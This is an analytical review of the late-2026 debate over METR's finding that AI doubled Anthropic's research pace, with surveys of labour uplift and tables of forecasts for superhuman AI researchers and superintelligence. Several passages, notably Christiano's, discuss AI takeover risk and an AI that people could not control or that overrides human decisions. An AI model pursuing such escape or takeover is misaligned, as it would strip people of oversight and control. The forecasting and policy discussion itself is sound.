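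OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November post, includes a survey of researchers about such a trade. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Putting 30% into the formula gives an uplift of 1.3, and the headcount answer leads to about the same number. That uplift would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

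| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, converted by Tadepalli | 1.3 | Latest AI compared with GPT-5.2 |
| Kwa | About 2.5 | Anthropic's coding agents, spring 2026 |
| Anthropic staff, March | 4 | Own estimate of output |
| Cotra | Perhaps 10 | What doubled progress would require |
| Anthropic staff, October | 12 | Informal polls on internal models |

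The lowest figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it leaves out whatever help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, a capable model from late 2025 that they would still have if they gave up the latest AI. This matters less for explaining an acceleration that began around October 2025, since the relevant comparison is with the AI of that time rather than with no AI. The survey also covered a different company, and researchers may be bad at imagining working with 30% less compute. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by very much.

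The way people answer surveys probably accounts for some of the gap. Using AI, Tadepalli finished a review of METR's report in eight hours instead of about a week. Tadepalli could imagine reporting that fivefold speed-up in a survey, even though most of Tadepalli's work had not sped up nearly as much. People who say they are 12 times as productive might also hesitate to claim a 1,100% increase, which is the same thing.

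### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli argued that the lead of the company with the best internal models had shrunk, when it should have grown if AI were the main driver of progress. In the spring, Google's public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many observers had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a leading developer. By November, its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were doing very well on benchmarks. Yet the company's own measurements of research automation were closer to OpenAI's than to the acceleration METR described at Anthropic.

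This is reasonable evidence against the idea that a lead in internal AI is decisive. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's acceleration, since a company that is behind can catch up by adding compute or adopting methods others have already shown to work. Anthropic and OpenAI may also still be ahead in unreleased models, as Tadepalli accepts.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Anthropic already has the most useful evidence, which is how much compute its researchers used for experiments each month. If compute use stayed close to trend while progress doubled, the labour uplift must be large, and Cotra's estimate is about right. If compute use rose to two or three times the trend, a much smaller uplift is enough to explain the doubling.

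Anthropic could also ask its own researchers OpenAI's survey question. By Tadepalli's conversion, researchers with a 10x uplift should be willing to give up 94% of their compute to keep the AI, and even with Kwa's figure of 2.5x they should be willing to give up 67%. Answers near 30% would be hard to reconcile with either figure. Asking about having no AI at all, as well as about having an older model, would help.

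An experiment would measure the speedup better than a survey, but METR could not run a proper trial because programmers now strongly dislike working without AI. A company could instead give a new internal model to some research teams a few weeks before others, choosing the teams at random and keeping their compute equal. Without such an experiment, the timing of past progress would provide some evidence. METR knows when each internal model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could check whether progress sped up after those dates or after new chips arrived.

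The coming year will also test whether AI is the main cause of the faster pace. If it is, the pace should rise well above twice the old rate even if research compute stays on trend. If the main cause was extra chips or the one-time move to larger models, the pace should level off. Telling these cases apart will require benchmarks that the best models haven't nearly solved, and Anthropic is running out of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

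## The disagreement over how soon superintelligence could follow (late 2026)

In the three weeks after METR's assessment of Anthropic, some well-known forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI forward by a year or more. Other researchers thought the assessment had little bearing on superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project made one of the biggest changes to its forecasts. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued in 2025 that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026)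 he expects it by 2030.

Patel then interviewed others in the dispute. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his forecast as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, compared theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but that some were overreacting. He also asked, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), why anyone had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting.

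Karthik Tadepalli was more sceptical, arguing that people were revising their views too quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving fast but think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. In September, before METR's assessment, Lambert (2026) collected some slower forecasts in *Where I stand on RSI*. They came from the AI researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, and from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher.

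In the table, a dash means that the forecaster attached no condition about a slowdown to the figure.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | TED-AI (better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Christiano, 16 November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Yes |
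| Mowshowitz, 18 November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing is close by the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | – |
| Schulman, September | AI better than top experts at all computer work, including projects lasting years | 3 to 4 years | – |
| Millidge, September | The same, in areas that AI companies focus on | About 5 years | – |
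| O'Neill, September | The same, in all areas | 5 to 10 years | – |
| Erdil, 27 November | AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |
| Ngo, September | Superintelligence | Not within 8 years | Yes |
| Tadepalli, 22 November | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027 | – |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 10 November | Transformation of society | No date | – |

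### Where they only seem to disagree

Some of these people use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Mowshowitz applies it to a SAR as well as to TED-AI. Tadepalli describes the AI Futures Project as predicting superintelligence in 2027, although the group defines superintelligence as a step beyond TED-AI. Patel's milestone is roughly TED-AI, while Christiano's is closer to superintelligence in the strict sense.

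Several of the gaps between forecasts shrink when differences in milestone are taken into account. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 slightly above 50%, and Mowshowitz puts it slightly below. Christiano's 1 in 3 is consistent with the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, because his target is harder than TED-AI and his deadline is slightly earlier. Schulman's forecast of three to four years from September 2026 gives a date of about 2030, the same as Patel's.

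Erdil told Patel the chance was 10% to 20% over the next three years, which Patel reported in the introduction as about 20% before 2029. If the chance is spread evenly, 20% over three years is about 14% before 2029. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, a much broader milestone than an AI that outperforms experts. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, a similar change in the question moved the median answer by 69 years.

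Forecasts of how much AI will help researchers have the same problem. In September, Schulman thought a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity was about two years away, and O'Neill thought it would take five to ten. A month later, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in informal polls. The two groups probably meant different things by a productivity gain. According to Lambert, O'Neill saw the bottleneck as absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next, whereas people who are asked how much AI speeds up their work may think mainly of the tasks they use it for. Anthropic may instead have been years ahead of what well-informed outsiders believed.

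In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that help sort the rest of the dispute: that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Erdil mainly doubts the claim about self-improvement, Tadepalli questions the step to superintelligence, and Kapoor and colleagues mostly dispute the claim about transforming the world. These disagreements are about facts, so better definitions won't resolve them.

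### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The group started from METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this it estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.

The group estimated that a 1.7-fold speed-up put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If chips and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, this overall speed-up means that algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as normal, a pace the scenario's agents reach only after early 2026.

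This result was odd because most other measures were behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The acceleration may be too recent to have affected those measures much. The 1.7 figure may also be too high.

The group then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

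| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
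| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at the recent rate and that further automation doesn't speed it up. It still gives a much earlier date than the group's August forecasts did, because the recent rate is so much higher than the historical one.

Extrapolating the reported uplift gives the latest date. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in March and 12 in October, a doubling about every four and a half months. If that trend continued, the uplift would be around 300 by mid-2028. The group thinks that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the staff may overestimate their own speed.

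Patel notes that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The index method assumes that each extra point of capability will keep adding more to research productivity than the one before, as it has recently. It gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence about a year from now, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

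The methods in the table are less independent than they look. Most use data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same acceleration or the same staff polls. If Anthropic's numbers overstate AI's contribution, many of the dates are too early.

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different parameter values. The group got the February date by keeping only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. Automation also speeds up later progress in these runs, so they reach a SAR sooner than the straight line implies. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up in a typical run had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

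Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. There are two ways to react to such a surprise. One is to accept the measurement and discard the simulations that don't fit, as the filter does. The other is to suspect the measurement. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were much smaller (both numbers are invented). Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real rises only to

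$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 25\%.$$

Someone who already thought the model was too pessimistic would end up with a higher estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model that could explain the surprise but reached no strong conclusions. The unexplained surprise is a problem for the filtered forecast, because a model that is wrong about how AI reached its present speed may also be wrong about what comes next.

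The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Tadepalli analysed research compute and attributed only 44% of the acceleration to AI, which gives a speed-up of $2^{0.44}$, or 1.36, on the same logarithmic scale. Filtering for 1.36 would keep a slower set of runs. The group's headline forecasts are more cautious than the filtered model, but the group named METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on them.

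### Whether AI research is as checkable as mathematics

Patel bases his case on how quickly AI became good at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI surpasses the best people within a few years wherever a program can check answers and the model can practise thousands of times. He thinks this applies to AI research too, because a company can measure whether a change to its training recipe produces a better model.

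Toby Ord has objected that mathematics is more than proof. He says AI can settle questions that people have already posed, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees but draws the opposite lesson, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He adds that those abilities matter less in AI research. Working through a long list of random conjectures has limited value for mathematicians, who want to understand things, but AI companies mainly want to know what works and would gladly pay for the equivalent in their field.

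Patel gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers had seen the advantages of attention before the 2017 paper, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the architecture two years earlier. Patel believes current AI is well suited to finding such combinations because it is persistent and can draw on many neighbouring fields. But the ideas worth combining are easier to pick out in hindsight than they were in 2015. An AI doing research would have to find the good combination among many bad ones and run the experiments that tell them apart.

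The biggest weakness in the analogy is the amount of computation needed to test ideas in AI research. A computer can check most proofs with little computation, while Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for a single run to test one training recipe. Small experiments need less, but they don't always predict what will work in a large model. Much of AI research can be checked in principle but takes too much computation for a model to practise it thousands of times.

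Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that a developer has to define a measure before a model can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure the model can't game. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the loss on unseen text is already a precise measure of success for next-token training (Patel, 2026). He also proposed broader tests, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He argued that a general improvement should show up on many such tests at once, just as the transformer, built for translation, also proved good at generating images.

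The point about loss is sound, but it applies to only part of what companies now do. Reward training has no equally good measure, because a rising score on held-back problems doesn't guarantee progress on other tests. Patel's broader tests are harder to game, but they are slow and expensive to run, and nobody has shown that an AI can improve steadily by optimizing for them.

Wu also argued that much of AI progress comes from good data. Patel had paid for a study of this by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in next-token training than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it and generated artificial text, which they can do without expertise in subjects outside machine learning. Patel concludes that automated AI researchers could make these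 improvements too. The study is good evidence about text that already exists, but it doesn't show that filtering could supply skills that people have hardly written down, such as a video editor's judgement.

Direct tests of AI as a researcher are less encouraging than the comparison with mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that leading AI agents produced in an open-ended research test. Kapoor's team sees a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which matters because such results go out of date quickly.

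In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with records of how companies use AI. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's time horizons to the best models of 1 September gives 26.7 hours. By Naam's calculation, the figure for real work is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, so the extrapolated figure is 133 and 177 times as long. Part of the gap arises because he compared the companies' models with the best model anywhere. Matching each company's own models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

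This comparison is uncertain because the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Some may have been impossible, for example, so even an excellent researcher would not have completed 80% of them. Naam also had to estimate METR horizons from another benchmark, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead. He discusses all three objections, but it is hard to attribute a ratio of 33 entirely to them.

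Part of the problem is reliability. OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so the tasks they complete about half the time are at least ten times as long as the ones they complete 80% of the time. That gap is more than three doublings, compared with about two on METR's tasks. An AI that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work, but it can't replace the researcher, because someone has to notice its failures.

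Arvind Narayanan, one of Kapoor's co-authors, thinks the same Anthropic chart that the AI Futures Project extrapolated implies neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence soon. In a note on the chart, he argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people will still do the essential work between tasks, which is harder to define, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did 100% of the tasks. Many companies already use AI to write nearly all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

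METR's finding is some evidence against this view, since Anthropic's models started improving much faster while AI took over more of the work. But METR also found that AI still added little on its own to the most important training work. Lambert similarly expects experiments to become ten times faster to design and run in the near future, while forming hypotheses and building intuition speed up much less.

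### From a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts everywhere

The AI Futures Project expects very little time to pass between a SAR and TED-AI. TED-AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything, including AI research, so it can't arrive before AI reaches SAR-level ability. A forecaster who gives a SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and TED-AI a 50% chance, must think that if a SAR arrives by then, there is a two-thirds chance that TED-AI will too. The headline forecast therefore depends heavily on the two arriving within months of each other.

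Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence doesn't bear on this step, because it concerns AI's progress in automating AI research. Many people who forecast later dates for superintelligence already accepted that AI might automate AI research. They expect a delay after that because an AI company can't quickly collect data on work in other fields, so METR's findings should not change their minds. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but has not taken a firm position on it.

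This criticism is fair because METR measured only well-specified tasks. An AI could be excellent at designing training runs and still lack the examples and feedback needed to learn commercial negotiation.

Kokotajlo replied to this kind of objection in his conversation with Erdil. In Patel's interview, he predicted that the limits of current AI, including its need for large amounts of data, would "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerated. A SAR could look for a better learning method instead of collecting millions of examples of every job, and the resulting AI could learn each job from a modest amount of experience, as people do.

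People prove that some system can learn this way, but they don't prove that an automated researcher could find a comparable method within months. Human researchers have wanted one for decades. Testing it would also take time, because the obvious way to find out whether an AI learns well from a month on the job is to have it work for a month. Simulations could shorten the test only if skills learned in them carried over to real work.

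Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill discussed these difficulties in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked for the most likely technical reason that the world might not be full of superintelligences in 2036. Millidge answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment without that skill carrying over to the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reward training already produces some generalisation. Schulman described a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so as they run into its weaknesses. He said nobody knows how many more times this will happen.

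O'Neill was less sure that today's methods could be refined indefinitely. He asked how far the combination of transformers and reward training is from the best learner that a chip could run. If the gap is large, AI researchers that mainly improve current methods could run out of improvements to make before they reach TED-AI. Finding a new method would then require the kind of originality that Ord thinks AI has yet to show.

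Patel replies to critics that progress in AI has never been confined to one field. GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, but it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, even though nobody designed each improvement separately. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. He thinks that after such a year, AI would be broadly capable in the way that people are.

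The evidence supports him more on breadth than on speed. Models have improved at many kinds of work over the past year, including freelance projects. But companies were collecting new data and building new training tasks throughout that time. If those efforts, many of them outside AI research, produced much of the improvement, then speeding up AI research alone would not produce similar gains at the same rate.

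Christiano responds to the data problem differently, arguing that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that would leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. It would not need to be the best at every job. The exact date of TED-AI would then matter less for safety, because an AI with gaps in its skills could become dangerous first. Christiano puts the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, or well above 10% if companies press ahead without precautions that would slow them down.

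### Whether experiment compute limits the speed

Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. He doesn't rule one out, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to consider it likely. His own group's earlier study of chess programs gives this view some support, since it estimated $r$ to be below 1, too low for such an explosion.

In the interview, he described this outcome as something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up. The extra research labour needed depends on how easily labour can replace compute. With the supply of chips fixed, the standard formula with equal weights requires 63 times as much labour if the elasticity of substitution is 2, and 400 times as much if it is 1. At 0.83 it requires about 200,000 times as much, and at 0.5 no amount is enough. Forecasters who agree about how many AI researchers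 a company will be able to run can therefore still disagree completely about how much progress will speed up.

Those expecting an intelligence explosion point to the speed of AI labour and the absence of visible obstacles. Patel estimates that AI already works at about ten times human speed, and it can work around the clock. Cotra started from METR's doubling and asked what would follow if each gain sped up the next. The naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement in his first reading of METR's findings, but warned that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

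Such an extrapolation is rightly called "naive". METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year is important, but compute for experiments becomes a tighter limit as labour grows. A company could therefore see little sign of that limit at a speed-up of 2 and still be held back by it at 20. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra chips, as Tadepalli argues, the company may already have been working around the limit.

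In September, Naam (2026) made the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion. He calculated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he still expects very fast progress. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) lists among Naam’s reasons for doubting an explosion the diminishing returns to research, the exponentially growing resources needed to maintain the pace, OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and the lack of any sign yet of faster progress.

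METR's assessment has considerably weakened that last reason, at least for Anthropic, but the argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on it. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

Naam's range greatly understates the uncertainty about how far AI is from sustaining its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop would need to be less than twice as strong as it is now for AI to do so. Both calculations use limited public data. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

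Lambert expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which AI helps companies keep up their pace as costs grow exponentially but does not cause runaway acceleration. He gives three reasons: too little of AI research can be automated, adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and both resources and company politics limit the training of strong models. He also doubts that AI companies can keep spending the same share of their growing compute on research once they face investors who care about profits. Anthropic has since gone public, so its accounts may soon give outsiders some evidence of this.

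He warns that impressive gains in the coming year won't necessarily show that AI is improving itself. Companies can now set thousands of agents to work on an important problem, which should produce such gains either way. These gains come from using more compute on each problem, so they will grow only as fast as the supply of compute.

### How quickly the world would change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but needed people to reorganise their work around them. With Bommasani, they now describe AI as transformative and take its automation of AI research seriously. They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

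Medicine is their main example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly tend to overlook this stage. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat the delay as fixed, because society could speed up trials, for instance by allowing more testing in computer simulations.

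Science may have a similar lag. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Institutions reward output because it is easy to count, whereas progress often becomes clear only years later. AI could make this worse if researchers use similar models and their ideas become more alike. An AI company is partly protected because it learns fairly soon whether its new model is better, but it could still fill its research programme with safe variations on the same idea.

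The usual reply is that a superintelligence would find ways around human delays. This is plausible for some delays. For example, an AI that could reliably simulate the human body would reduce the need for clinical trials. The reply is less convincing where a delay protects something people value, such as the right to refuse a treatment or to vote on a law, unless the AI can override those people. Christiano worries about that possibility. A slow-moving economy would offer little protection against an AI that humans can't control, because the AI would not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt it.

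Kapoor and colleagues are therefore partly talking about a different outcome from Christiano. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic growth, but it is much weaker evidence about when a company will have a superhuman AI inside its own data centre. Forecasters who expect a SAR in 2027 could accept everything Kapoor and colleagues write about hospitals without changing their date.

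Smith questions whether the argument over an explosion matters much in practice. Introducing Naam's essay in September, he said he was agnostic about whether an explosion would happen. He wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an explosion happened in 2027. By November he had grown more sceptical that debates about AI safety should focus on self-improvement.

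Ngo's forecast is similar. He expects no superintelligence within eight years, but he thinks the world will be changing so fast that people who predicted it sooner will feel they were right. Williams argues more generally that the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale. They give reasons to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven abilities and more gradual change, but not a different eventual outcome.

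How soon superintelligence arrives still greatly affects what governments and companies can do. Arrival in 2040 would leave time to test new safety methods on several generations of increasingly capable models and to negotiate treaties, whereas if it comes in 2027, most of the work has to rely on existing methods and institutions. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR. Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Erdil, who thinks an explosion is much less likely, considers it too early to pause.

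Yet Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither thought the difference between 20% and 50% was enormous, and both thought the world needed a serious plan in either case, including better relations with China if a global treaty might be necessary. Mowshowitz suggests that any such plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and remain viable if it doesn't.
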